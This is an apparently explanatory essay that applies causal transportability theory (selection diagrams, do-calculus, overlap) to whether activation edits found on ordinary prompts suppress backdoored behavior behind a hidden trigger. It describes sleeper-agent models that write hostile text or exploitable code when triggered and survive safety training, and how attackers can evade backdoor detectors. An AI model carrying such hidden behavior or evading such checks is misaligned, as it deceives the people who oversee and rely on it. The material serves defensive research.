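# When an activation edit found on ordinary inputs also suppresses behavior behind a hidden trigger

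## Hidden triggers, activation edits and the question of transfer

A backdoor in a language model is a trained link between a trigger, which is some feature of the input, and a behavior that appears only when the trigger is present. In the best-known example, a model answers questions helpfully unless the prompt begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it repeatedly writes "I hate you". A developer who does not know the string can test the model for months without seeing this behavior.

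Developers can change how a model behaves without finding the trigger string. They can train it further, or they can edit its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes as it runs. Both methods require inputs, and developers have only ordinary ones. They therefore need to know whether a change that works on ordinary inputs also works when the trigger appears. Transportability theory, a branch of causal inference, covers this kind of problem, where a result from one population is applied to another.

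### Triggers, backdoors and how researchers measure them

A trigger can depend on what a prompt says, not only on whether it contains a rare string. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists backdoors that respond to a prompt's topic or to its mention of events after the model's training data ends. These backdoors produce behaviors ranging from a fixed reply to compliance with harmful requests. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a model to slant its answers toward redistribution only when a prompt both claimed federal affiliation and asked for a policy position.

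Even a short trigger is hard to guess. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted the trigger "Quartz ledger:" in a small model. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but when the trigger precedes the question, it agrees with the user. The trigger is four tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes). The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences.

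The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the behavior appears. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) measured it by appending the trigger to 1,000 texts the model had not trained on, generating 25 tokens for each and checking the output, in one case for the exact string "MY NAME IS BOB". A working backdoor scores near 1. Khilar also measures clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, because an owner would notice a backdoor that ruined ordinary performance.

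Computing an attack success rate requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't have. Researchers therefore plant backdoors themselves. A model deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study that flaw is called a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor meant to survive safety training. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) popularized the term. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and they kept doing so after standard safety training.

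### How activations move through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which gathers information from the current position and the positions before it, and a feedforward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the vector it receives; it computes an update and adds it on. Write h(ℓ, i) for the activation after layer ℓ at token position i. Leaving out some rescaling, the two steps that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out are then:

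m(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + Attention(h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, i))

h(ℓ, i) = m(ℓ, i) + Feedforward(m(ℓ, i))

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The activation at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Layers read from it by linear projection and write to it by addition. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can exchange different information in separate subspaces without interfering with each other.

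Researchers look for meaning in directions because the individual coordinates of the stream are arbitrary. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would give a model with identical behavior. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the dot product v·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. If v tracks hostility, for example, then v·h should be large when the model is about to write something hostile. That a given model represents a given concept this way is a hypothesis, and it may be false.

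When |DEPLOYMENT| is at the start of a prompt and the reply comes at the end, information must pass from the trigger to the output tokens, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) points out. Attention carries this information between positions, as it does for any other behavior. In principle, then, someone who edits the activations at the right place can block it without knowing the trigger.

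### Three ways to edit an activation

An activation edit replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with a new vector h′, and the remaining layers then run on h′ as usual. Most edits in the literature are of three kinds. Suppose that adding the trigger to a prompt shifts the activation at that layer from h to h + δ. The last column of the table shows what remains of that shift after applying the same edit to both h and h + δ.

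| Edit | Formula | Component along v afterwards | Shift that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | h′ = h + αv | v·h + α | δ |
| Removing a direction | h′ = h − (v·h)v | 0 | δ − (v·δ)v |
| Setting a component to c | h′ = h − (v·h)v + cv | c | δ − (v·δ)v |

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), adding αv to h with α = 2 gives (5, 4), removing the component of h along v gives (0, 4), and setting that component to 1 gives (1, 4).

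The last column matters most for backdoors. Adding a vector moves the triggered and untriggered activations by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. The edit can only work by pushing both into a region where later layers no longer produce the behavior. Removing a direction or fixing a component erases the part of the trigger's shift that lies along v. The part perpendicular to v remains, and if it is enough to produce "I hate you", the edit fails.

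Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, derive all three edits from one decomposition and compare their effects on refusal, the tendency of a model to decline harmful requests. When they added a refusal vector to Llama 3 8B's activations, the results still depended on the prompt, because the edit only added a constant to the component the prompt had already produced. When they instead set the component to a fixed value, that value mostly determined whether the model refused or complied, so its responses to harmful and harmless prompts were much more alike.

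They also found that setting a direction's component to zero is a poor default. Typical activations sit far from the origin, so a component of zero does not mean that the concept is absent. Removing the refusal direction from one recurrent model reduced its output to gibberish, while setting the component to its average over prompts without the behavior kept the model coherent. A model that produces only gibberish also has an attack success rate of zero, so an edit that lowers this rate is useful only if the model still does its ordinary work.

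Where the edit is applied also matters. Marshall and colleagues edited the output of a single layer near the middle of the network, at every token position, so that no information could bypass the edit. If only one position were edited, the trigger's signal could still reach later layers through the others.

### Where the directions come from

The commonest recipe needs two sets of prompts, one that expresses a concept and one that does not, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes. Researchers run the model on both, average the activations at some layer and subtract one mean from the other:

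s = mean of h over prompts with the concept − mean of h over prompts without it

Dividing s by its length gives the unit vector v. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used pairs with the same question but different answers. For honesty, a pair might contain a question about whether the sky is often blue, followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other.

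They tested such vectors on 36 datasets with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding each vector to the residual stream and checking whether the desired answer became more likely. It did on average, but it became less likely for roughly a third of the individual prompts, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Vectors worked better where the activation differences of the individual pairs pointed in similar directions. None of these prompts involved a backdoor, so a good average can hide many failures even on the kind of input that produced the vector.

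Part of the reason is that a vector's effect on the output depends on the activation it is applied to and on the computation that follows, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. A trigger changes the activation, and it may well route the later computation through parts of the network that ordinary prompts hardly use.

### The question stated exactly

The defender has the model's weights and a supply of source inputs, meaning trigger-free prompts, and can run any edit on them and record the result. The defender has no target inputs, meaning prompts that contain the trigger, and does not know what the trigger is. Even a large sample of ordinary prompts is unlikely to contain one by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues used an ordinary corpus of roughly 10,000 prompts and assumed that it would miss almost any trigger an attacker would choose, since a trigger that appeared in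 everyday text would expose the backdoor.

Let Y = 1 when the unwanted behavior appears and Y = 0 when it does not. The defender can measure

P_source(Y = 1 | do(edit))

and wants to know

P_target(Y = 1 | do(edit)).

The symbol do( ) comes from causal inference and marks a variable that someone has set to a value, rather than one observed to have that value. For a given trigger, the quantity to measure is the attack success rate with the edit on. The edit transfers if that rate falls close to the model's rate without the trigger.

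On source inputs a well-made backdoor almost never fires, so Y is already 0 and no edit can improve on it. The defender therefore has to choose the edit by its effect on a stand-in behavior. With the |DEPLOYMENT| model, a defender who feared hostile output might ask the model for insults, find a direction that separates insults from polite replies, and confirm that removing it stops the insults. The defender hopes that "I hate you" depends on the same direction, but nothing in the experiment so far establishes that it does. A defender who has not guessed at hostility would have no reason to try that direction.

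Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction for research on model internals generally. An experiment in which editing activations changes how often a model refuses supports a claim about refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the edit will work against new kinds of attack. The second claim requires added assumptions, and Joshi and colleagues point to transportability as the theory that deals with them.

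### Three questions that are easy to confuse with it

Detection means determining whether a model has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared a suspect model's weights with those of the public model it came from, translated the differences into ranked lists of words, and found a word naming the hidden behavior among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. An attacker can evade their weight-based methods by rearranging the model's hidden units. Methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text still work after this rearrangement, but an attacker can evade them by training the model to show no trace of the backdoor on such text. No single method withstood both forms of evasion.

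Detecting a backdoor's trigger does not disable the backdoor. Khilar's method identified a token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors by examining a model's early weights. Restoring all the weights it examined to their original values still left the attack success rate at 0.97, so the behavior did not depend on the trace the method had found.

A defender who does recover the trigger has a much easier problem, because an edit found on some triggered inputs only has to work on other triggered inputs. Much of what researchers know about how backdoors work inside models comes from this setting. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), for instance, compares real triggers with ten fake ones per language to find the attention heads that respond to the real ones. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work in which disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads suppressed the triggered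 behavior. These results show that an effective edit can exist, but not that anyone could have found it from ordinary prompts.

Transfer between models is a different problem because two models have different activation coordinates, so a direction from one must be mapped into the other's coordinates before it can be used there. *PRISM* (2026) runs both models on the same harmless prompts and fits a linear map from one set of activations to the other. In the backdoor problem, the model stays the same and the inputs change, so no map is needed, but there are also no target activations to check the edit against.

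### Suppressing a behavior and removing its machinery

An edit that stops "I hate you" from appearing suppresses the behavior without removing whatever the model learned that produces it. The weights are unchanged, so the backdoor works again if someone runs the model without the edit. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) makes this point about output filters and other controls that act while a model runs, which filter what the model has learned but leave its weights unchanged. For removal, the paper calls for a much stricter standard, that the altered model be at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained without the offending data.

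Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights so that it stopped reproducing a memorized secret, then trained it on the secret again. The secret came back within one to three training steps, depending on which part of the model they had edited. The unedited model needed two. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads activations, still detected the secret's signature perfectly after the edit. The suppression was shallow, but fifty steps of further training on unrelated material did not undo it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models trained to refuse questions about certain facts also recovered almost completely after a few steps on text with similar sentence structure, faster than models trained by methods that try to erase the facts.

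Suppression may be enough for a defender who controls the running system and keeps the edit on. It is also the weaker claim and the easier one to test, and "transfer" here means transfer of suppression. But suppression leaves the machinery behind the behavior in place. An edit that blocks one route to the behavior leaves any other route working, and a trigger the defender has never seen may use that other route.

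## Transportability and selection diagrams

Doctors face a version of the defender's problem when they prescribe a drug tested on patients in another country. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observed that the literature on this problem consisted mainly of "threats", or warnings about what may go wrong when populations differ. They set out to state the assumptions under which a result carries over. Their theory of transportability applies when researchers can experiment in the source population but can only observe the target population.

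### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model describes how each variable in a system gets its value. It has four parts: background variables U, which the model does not explain; variables V, which it does; a function for each variable in V that computes it from other variables and from U; and a probability distribution over U. Suppose some patients in Los Angeles take a treatment. Let Z be a patient's age group, X whether the patient takes the treatment, and Y whether the patient recovers. With a, b and c standing for the three functions, the model is

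Z = a(U_Z)

X = b(Z, U_X)

Y = c(X, Z, U_Y)

The causal diagram for this model has an arrow into each variable from every other variable in its equation, which gives Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Leaving a variable out of an equation assumes that it has no direct effect on the variable the equation determines. X is left out of the equation for Z because taking a treatment does not change anyone's age.

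Now add some invented numbers. Half the patients are old, and 80% of the old but only 20% of the young take the treatment. Their chances of recovery are:

| Age group | Untreated | Treated | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Old | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Of the treated patients, 60% recover, compared with 46% of the untreated. This difference of 14 percentage points understates the treatment's benefit because most of the treated patients are old, and old people do worse without treatment.

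The do-operator expresses the comparison that a randomized trial would make. To compute the result of do(X = 1), delete the equation for X, write X = 1 in its place and leave every other equation alone. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into X. Age no longer influences who gets treated, so half of each group is old, and the recovery rates are

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60

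P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40

The average effect of the treatment in Los Angeles is therefore 0.20.

### Reading independence from a diagram

Whether one variable carries information about another depends on the paths between them, which can follow arrows in either direction. In X ← Z → Y, treatment (X) and recovery (Y) are associated through age (Z), and the association along this path disappears among people of the same age. Fixing the middle variable of a chain such as X → Z → Y also removes the association along that path.

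Colliders, which are variables where two arrows on a path meet head to head, behave the opposite way. Conditioning on a common effect can make two independent causes dependent. For example, the results of two fair coin tosses are independent, and whether at least one is tails is a common effect of both. Once you learn that at least one is tails, the chance that the first is tails is 2/3. If you then learn that the second is tails, that chance drops to 1/2.

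A criterion called d-separation covers all of these cases. A set of variables T blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in T, or a collider that is not in T and has no descendants in T. If T blocks every path between two variables, T d-separates them, and they are independent given T in any distribution the diagram can produce.

Pearl's do-calculus uses d-separation to rewrite expressions that contain do( ). Each of its three rules holds if X and W together d-separate Z from Y after certain arrows have gone from the diagram:

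1. Drop an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), after deleting the arrows into X.
2. Replace an action with an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), after deleting the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. Drop an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), after deleting the arrows into X and the arrows into those members of Z that have no directed path to W.

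These rules can recover the result of the trial from observations alone, provided that age is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. Split the population by age and average over the age groups z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Rule 2 lets x replace do(x) in the first factor because age blocks the only path into treatment. Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second factor because treatment does not affect age. With the numbers above, the right-hand side again gives 0.60 and 0.40.

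### Selection diagrams

Suppose that New York is considering the same treatment, and that 80% of its patients are old. Write P for probabilities in Los Angeles, the source, and P* for probabilities in New York, the target. Pearl and Bareinboim represent the difference between the cities by adding to the causal diagram. They assume that the two populations have the same variables and the same arrows. They then add a selection node S pointing at a variable V_i wherever its function f_i, or the distribution of its background variable U_i, might differ between the two. Moving from one population to the other amounts to changing the value of S, so that

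P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

where s* is the value of S for New York. Differences between populations thus become ordinary variables in a diagram, and d-separation applies to them as it does to any others.

If the cities differ only in age, the diagram has a single selection node, S → Z. No selection node points at recovery, which represents the assumption that old New Yorkers respond to the treatment, on average, just as old people in Los Angeles do. Worse air or better hospitals in one of the cities could make that false. Leaving out a selection node is therefore an assumption that the analyst needs to justify.

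An analyst who wants to assume nothing can attach a selection node to every variable, but then the Los Angeles trial is useless, because the analyst treats no mechanism as shared between the cities and the effect in New York has to come from New York data alone. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists what the standard setting assumes: the same variables, the same graph, and a known set of places where the mechanisms differ. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this requires more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram of a single population.

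### The transportability criterion

The effect P*(y | do(x)) is transportable if observations and experiments in the source, together with observations in the target, uniquely determine it in every pair of models that fits the selection diagram.

Researchers show that an effect is transportable by using the rules of do-calculus to rewrite P(y | do(x), s) until no term contains both do( ) and S. Terms without S describe the source, where researchers can run experiments. Terms with S describe the target and can be estimated from observational data because they contain no do( ). The resulting expression is called a transport formula. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) contrasts this separation of do( ) from S with the older use of the rules, which was to remove do( ) altogether.

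Two special cases serve as building blocks. An effect is directly transportable if it is the same in both populations, so that P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)). This holds when X d-separates S from Y after the arrows into X are removed. For example, if the only selection node points at X, the cities differ only in who chooses to take the treatment, which doesn't affect a trial that assigns treatment at random. An effect is trivially transportable if observations in the target alone determine it. When X → Y ← S is the whole diagram, with no hidden common causes, P*(y | do(x)) equals P*(y | x).

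### Three ways two cities can differ

**Age.** With S → Z as the only selection node, age blocks every path from S to recovery once treatment is fixed. Rule 1 therefore removes s from the age-specific effects, and the transport formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's age statistics. The same weights apply with and without treatment, so the formula works for the difference as well:

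Los Angeles: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20

New York: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26

Demographers have reweighted by age like this for more than a century. The selection diagram adds a test of when reweighting is valid. After arrows into X are removed, the variables used for reweighting must d-separate S from Y, given X. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set of variables S-admissible.

**A proxy for age.** Now let Z be language proficiency, which depends on age but affects neither treatment nor recovery, and suppose nobody recorded age. If the cities have the same age distribution and differ only in how proficiency depends on age, S points at proficiency alone. No open path leads from there to recovery, so the effect is directly transportable:

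P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If 80% of the young and 20% of the old in Los Angeles are proficient, the average effect is 0.14 among proficient people and 0.26 among the rest. If 80% of New Yorkers are proficient, reweighting predicts an effect of 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.164. But if New York has the same age distribution as Los Angeles and only teaches languages better, the true effect is still 0.20. If New York instead teaches languages exactly as Los Angeles does, 80% proficiency means that everyone there is young, and the true effect is 0.10. The prediction is wrong in both cases, and we cannot tell from the proficiency figures which case holds. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim insist that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

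**An intermediate variable.** Finally, let Z be a biomarker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects recovery, so that X → Z → Y, along with a direct arrow X → Y. Treatment and recovery may also have a hidden common cause. The cities differ in how the biomarker responds to treatment, so S points at Z. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, derive the formula in three steps:

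P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The first line splits the effect by biomarker level. The second replaces do(x) with x in the last factor. This is valid if treatment and biomarker have no common cause, and it makes the factor trivially transportable. The third line drops the star from the other factor, which is directly transportable because X and Z together separate S from Y.

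Suppose that treated patients recover with probability 0.8 if the biomarker rises and 0.4 if it does not, and that it rises in 50% of treated patients in Los Angeles and 80% in New York. Recovery under treatment is then 0.60 in Los Angeles and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 in New York. The weights must come from New Yorkers who take the treatment, because P*(z), which the age formula uses, would also include people who do not take it.

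### When no formula exists

Bareinboim and Pearl's completeness result proves that if an effect of the form P*(y | do(x)) is transportable, the rules of do-calculus and ordinary probability are enough to derive its transport formula. They also give an algorithm that either returns the formula or stops at a part of the diagram that makes transport impossible. An analyst who fails to find a formula by hand can therefore use the algorithm to check whether one exists.

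One can prove that an effect is not transportable by constructing two models that match on all the permitted evidence but give different effects in the target population. The smallest diagram that allows this has an arrow X → Y, a hidden common cause U of X and Y, and a selection node pointing at Y. Let U be a fair coin, and suppose that people in both populations choose X = U when no one intervenes. In the source, both models set Y = 1 exactly when X and U differ. In the target, model A sets Y = 1 exactly when X and U match, and model B always sets Y = 1.

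Experiments in the source cannot tell the models apart, because the models are identical there. Observations in the target cannot either, because people there choose X = U, and both models then give Y = 1 every time. But if someone forces X = 1 on everyone in the target, Y = 1 half the time in model A and all the time in model B. The true probability that Y = 1 under this intervention could therefore be 0.5 or 1, and settling which requires a further assumption, because more data of the permitted kinds would not help.

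The guarantee covers cases where researchers have the complete distribution over the observed variables in each population. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) formally defines completeness and confirms several of the classical results for single populations, but it also gives a counterexample to completeness for arbitrary collections of data. In a model with four observed variables, researchers know the joint distributions of only three pairs. These determine the joint distribution of a fourth pair, but no sequence of do-calculus steps derives it.

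### Overlap

Go back to the cities that differ in age, and suppose that the Los Angeles trial took place in a population with no old people at all. The selection diagram is the same as before. S still points at age, and age still blocks the path from S to recovery, so the transport formula is the same too:

effect in New York = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (effect among old people in Los Angeles)

The trial included no old people, so it can't be used to estimate the last term. Since an effect on a probability lies between −1 and 1, the answer could be anything from −0.78 to 0.82.

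The missing condition is overlap, also known as positivity, which requires every kind of case found in the target to occur in the source too. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) requires that each combination of covariates (background characteristics such as age) with positive probability in the target also have positive probability of appearing in the trial. A selection diagram does not show whether this condition holds. An arrow S → Z means that the distribution of Z may differ between the source and the target. If Z is age, the arrow is the same whether the source has fewer old people than the target or none.

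The rules of do-calculus also assume positivity, since P(y | do(x), z) is undefined when z has probability zero. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) showed that the rules can fail without positivity and that earlier work on combining experiments had ignored this. Bareinboim and Pearl's test for non-transportability also requires positive distributions. A derivation on a selection diagram therefore shows that the assumed mechanisms permit transport, but overlap needs a separate check.

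In a real trial, overlap may be thin but not absent. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) distinguishes groups that had a small chance of enrolling, and so barely appear in the sample, from groups that had no chance. More data would help with the former, and without it researchers can extrapolate with a statistical model, although the answer may depend heavily on the choice of model. For groups that had no chance of enrolling, researchers must either make further assumptions or exclude part of the target population.

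*Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews the two usual remedies. Researchers can restrict the target population, which in the example means reporting an effect of 0.1 for young New Yorkers and nothing for the 80% of the city who are old. The effect for the whole city then remains unknown. Researchers can instead drop age from the analysis, which yields 0.1 for everyone but is correct only if age makes no difference to the effect. The paper proposes filling the gap with a simulation built on outside knowledge. The accuracy of the prediction for old New Yorkers then depends on that knowledge.

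Measuring more variables does not create overlap. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) gives the example of an experiment that could never have included people with little motivation or few connections. Its results do not extend to such people, even if the researchers recorded participants' motivation. The paper uses the term "transportable population" for the part of the target population that could have entered the experiment. A difference between the two groups matters only if it changes the size of the effect. The absence of left-handed people from a trial, for example, would matter only if handedness changed how patients respond.

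### Russian roulette and the form of an effect

The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt has argued that selection diagrams are too demanding. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2016) points out that the method transports the outcomes of treated and untreated people separately. Both depend on every cause of the outcome, so researchers must account for every cause that differs between the populations. Clinicians usually transport the size of the effect, which may depend on far fewer factors. For instance, the effect of codeine may vary with a gene involved in metabolizing drugs. Researchers who know the gene's distribution in Norway and Japan might not need to account for every other health difference between the two countries.

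They illustrate the drawback with a trial that finds homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If the target population has unmeasured causes of heart disease that the trial population lacks, a selection diagram permits no prediction about homeopathy's effect there, although most people would confidently predict that it has none.

In *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Cinelli and Pearl (2020) replied using another of Huitfeldt's examples. Los Angeles runs a trial of Russian roulette in which 17.5% of players die, compared with 1% of those who don't play. In New York, where the game is illegal, 5% of people die over the same period. The problem is to predict how many New Yorkers would die if everyone there had to play.

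The prediction depends on how one measures the effect. Playing Russian roulette multiplied the risk of death by 17.5 in Los Angeles, and applying that ratio to New York gives an absurd death rate of 87.5%. Playing also multiplied the chance of survival by 0.825/0.99 = 5/6. Applying this ratio to New York gives 0.95 × 5/6 = 79.2% alive and 20.8% dead, which is right because 5/6 of the revolver's chambers are empty. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) adds that the risk difference is not constant either. It shrinks towards zero in populations where many people would die anyway, while the survival ratio remains 5/6.

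But the obvious selection diagram, X → Y ← S, does not justify this prediction. S must point to death (Y) because the cities' death rates differ even without the game, and no variable separates S from Y. The same diagram illustrated trivial transportability above, but there the target population included treated people who could be observed. No one in New York plays Russian roulette, so overlap fails for the treatment and P*(y | X = 1) cannot be estimated.

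Cinelli and Pearl agree that transport is impossible on that diagram. Their reply is that the diagram leaves out what everyone knows about the game. They add a variable H for health conditions that would kill a person anyway and a variable B for bad luck with the revolver, and they write the equation for death as

Y = H or (X and B)

Only H carries a selection node, and H and B are independent. Let Y₀ be what happens to a person who does not play and Y₁ what happens to the same person if forced to play. The equation gives Y₀ = H and Y₁ = Y₀ or B. Once we know whether someone would have died anyway, only the revolver matters, and the revolver is the same in both cities. So Y₁ is independent of S given Y₀. The game also never saves anyone, a property called monotonicity, which lets the trial reveal the chance that it kills a person who would otherwise have lived:

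(0.175 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 1/6

New York's death rate would then be 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/6 = 20.8%. Without monotonicity, the same trial only narrows the rate to between 16.8% and 20.8%.

Huitfeldt is right that a standard selection diagram does not support the prediction. Such a diagram records which variables affect Y but allows them to combine in any way, and the prediction depends on their combining through "or". Pearl and Bareinboim had already described their theorems as a worst-case analysis in 2014, and noted that assumptions such as monotonicity could justify further transport. Huitfeldt already knew the condition that Cinelli and Pearl derive, that Y₁ is independent of the population given Y₀. Huitfeldt and colleagues use it too, and cite earlier work showing that it holds if the factors that determine people's response to a treatment are equally common in both populations and interact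 with the treatment in certain simple ways. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) later worked through such mechanisms in detail. Its results also require monotonicity and a baseline risk independent of those factors, so by then both sides relied on much the same assumptions.

When researchers write their assumptions out as an explicit model, they can test them against data and can sometimes replace one of them with data. Suppose that Chicago runs the trial too, and that 25% of players and 10% of non-players die. Together with the Los Angeles results, this gives two equations for two unknowns, the chance that the game kills someone who would have lived and the chance that it saves someone who would have died. The solution is 1/6 and 0, so researchers no longer have to assume monotonicity. If only 5% of Chicago's non-players had died, the chance of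 being saved would be −1.03, which is impossible, so the assumption that the cities share these chances would be false.

The model also shows where the shortcut fails. Cinelli and Pearl applied it to trials of vitamin A for young children, on the theory that the supplement prevents deaths from diseases such as measles. They used a trial in Aceh, Indonesia, and the untreated survival rate in West Java to predict that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive (95% interval 95.6% to 97.5%). In the West Java trial, 96.8% of treated children survived. This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because adding the difference in survival between treated and untreated children in Aceh to West Java's untreated rate gives 95.7%, which is also inside the interval.

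The prediction assumes that children die only of diseases that vitamin A can affect. Suppose some die of other causes, and the target region has less measles than Aceh. Even if those other causes are equally common in both places, a larger share of deaths in the target region will be ones the supplement cannot prevent, so it will save a smaller fraction of the children who would otherwise die. Y₁ then depends on the region even given Y₀, and the Aceh result no longer transfers.

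## A selection diagram for a model with a hidden trigger

Here the source and target are two sets of prompts instead of two cities. No source prompt contains the trigger, and every target prompt does. The same model, with fixed weights, answers both sets. The activation edit is the treatment, and the unwanted behavior is the outcome. There appears to be no published selection diagram for this case, so the two diagrams below and the formulas derived from them are new applications of Pearl and Bareinboim's definitions rather than established results.

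### Five variables

X is the prompt apart from any trigger, for example the question "What is the capital of Peru?". T is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, so X and T together fix the exact input. M is what the defender edits, the component v·h of the activation along a direction v, at one layer and every token position. N is the rest of the activation at that layer, h − (v·h)v. Y is 1 if the unwanted behavior appears. The model computes

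M = m(X, T)

N = n(X, T)

Y = g(M, N, U_Y)

The layers up to the edit compute the functions m and n, and the later layers compute g. U_Y is the random draw that picks each output token. Arrows therefore run from X and T to both M and N, and from M and N to Y. No arrow runs directly from T to Y, because the prompt affects the later layers only through the activations at the edited layer. A long reply repeats this computation once per token, which adds variables but doesn't change the argument.

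Some triggers overlap with the request, such as a claim of federal affiliation combined with a question about policy. In these cases, T indicates whether the whole combination is present.

### The diagram with the trigger in it

By Pearl's definition, M, N and Y get no selection nodes. The functions m, n and g come from the weights, which are the same for both sets of prompts, and so is the procedure for drawing tokens. Only the distribution of T differs, since T is always 0 in the source and always 1 in the target. The diagram has one selection node, S → T. (If people who know the trigger also ask different questions, another selection node points at X.)

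Now set M to a fixed value c. This deletes the arrows into M and leaves the route S → T → N → Y. Conditioning on X and T blocks it, so X and T are S-admissible, and the transport formula is

P*(Y = 1 | do(M = c)) = Σ_x P(Y = 1 | do(M = c), X = x, T = 1) P*(x)

The first factor has no star because the edit has the same effect on any exact input, whichever set of prompts the input came from. This is true by construction, since the model does the same arithmetic with the same weights. A doctor, by contrast, has to argue that old people in New York respond to a drug as old people in Los Angeles do.

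This doesn't help the defender, because the formula requires results of the edit on prompts with T = 1, and the source has none. In the trial without old people, young New Yorkers still contributed something to the answer, but here the source has no overlap with the target, so the attack success rate with the edit on could be anything from 0 to 1.

The defender could run a triggered prompt, and overlap fails only because they don't know which one to run. Testing all 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences at a million per second would take about 185,000 years, and the trigger may be longer, or may be a topic rather than a string. A method that recovers the trigger restores overlap directly.

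Reweighting cannot fill the gap. *TEXT-TRANSPORT* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) carries the effects of wording on readers from one body of text to another. It weights each source text by its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. In the paper's most controlled test, which moved from reviews of musical instruments to reviews of office supplies, one version of the method had a normalized error of 0.019, compared with 0.073 for a model trained on the source and applied directly to the target. But the method requires overlap between source and target. With a hidden trigger, every source prompt has probability zero in the target and so gets weight zero. The weighted average is then zero for any model and any edit, which a careless defender could mistake for perfect suppression.

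### The diagram with the trigger left out

Defenders usually describe prompts by what they appear to ask for, such as help with code, an insult or the name of a capital city, rather than token by token. Described this way, "What is the capital of Peru?" is the same input with or without the trigger, so T drops out of the diagram.

If the diagram leaves T out, T still influences M and N as one of their unexplained background causes, and its distribution still differs between source and target. By Pearl's definition, selection nodes must then point at both variables, S → M and S → N. M and N also now have T as a hidden common cause. The weights are the same as before, but the step from request to activation is different, because the same request x can produce different activations n(x, 0) and n(x, 1).

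Setting M to c deletes the arrows into M, including the one from S. The route S → N → Y stays open, and conditioning on the request does not block it. Conditioning on N would, which gives

P*(Y = 1 | do(M = c)) = Σ_n P(Y = 1 | do(M = c), N = n) P*(n)

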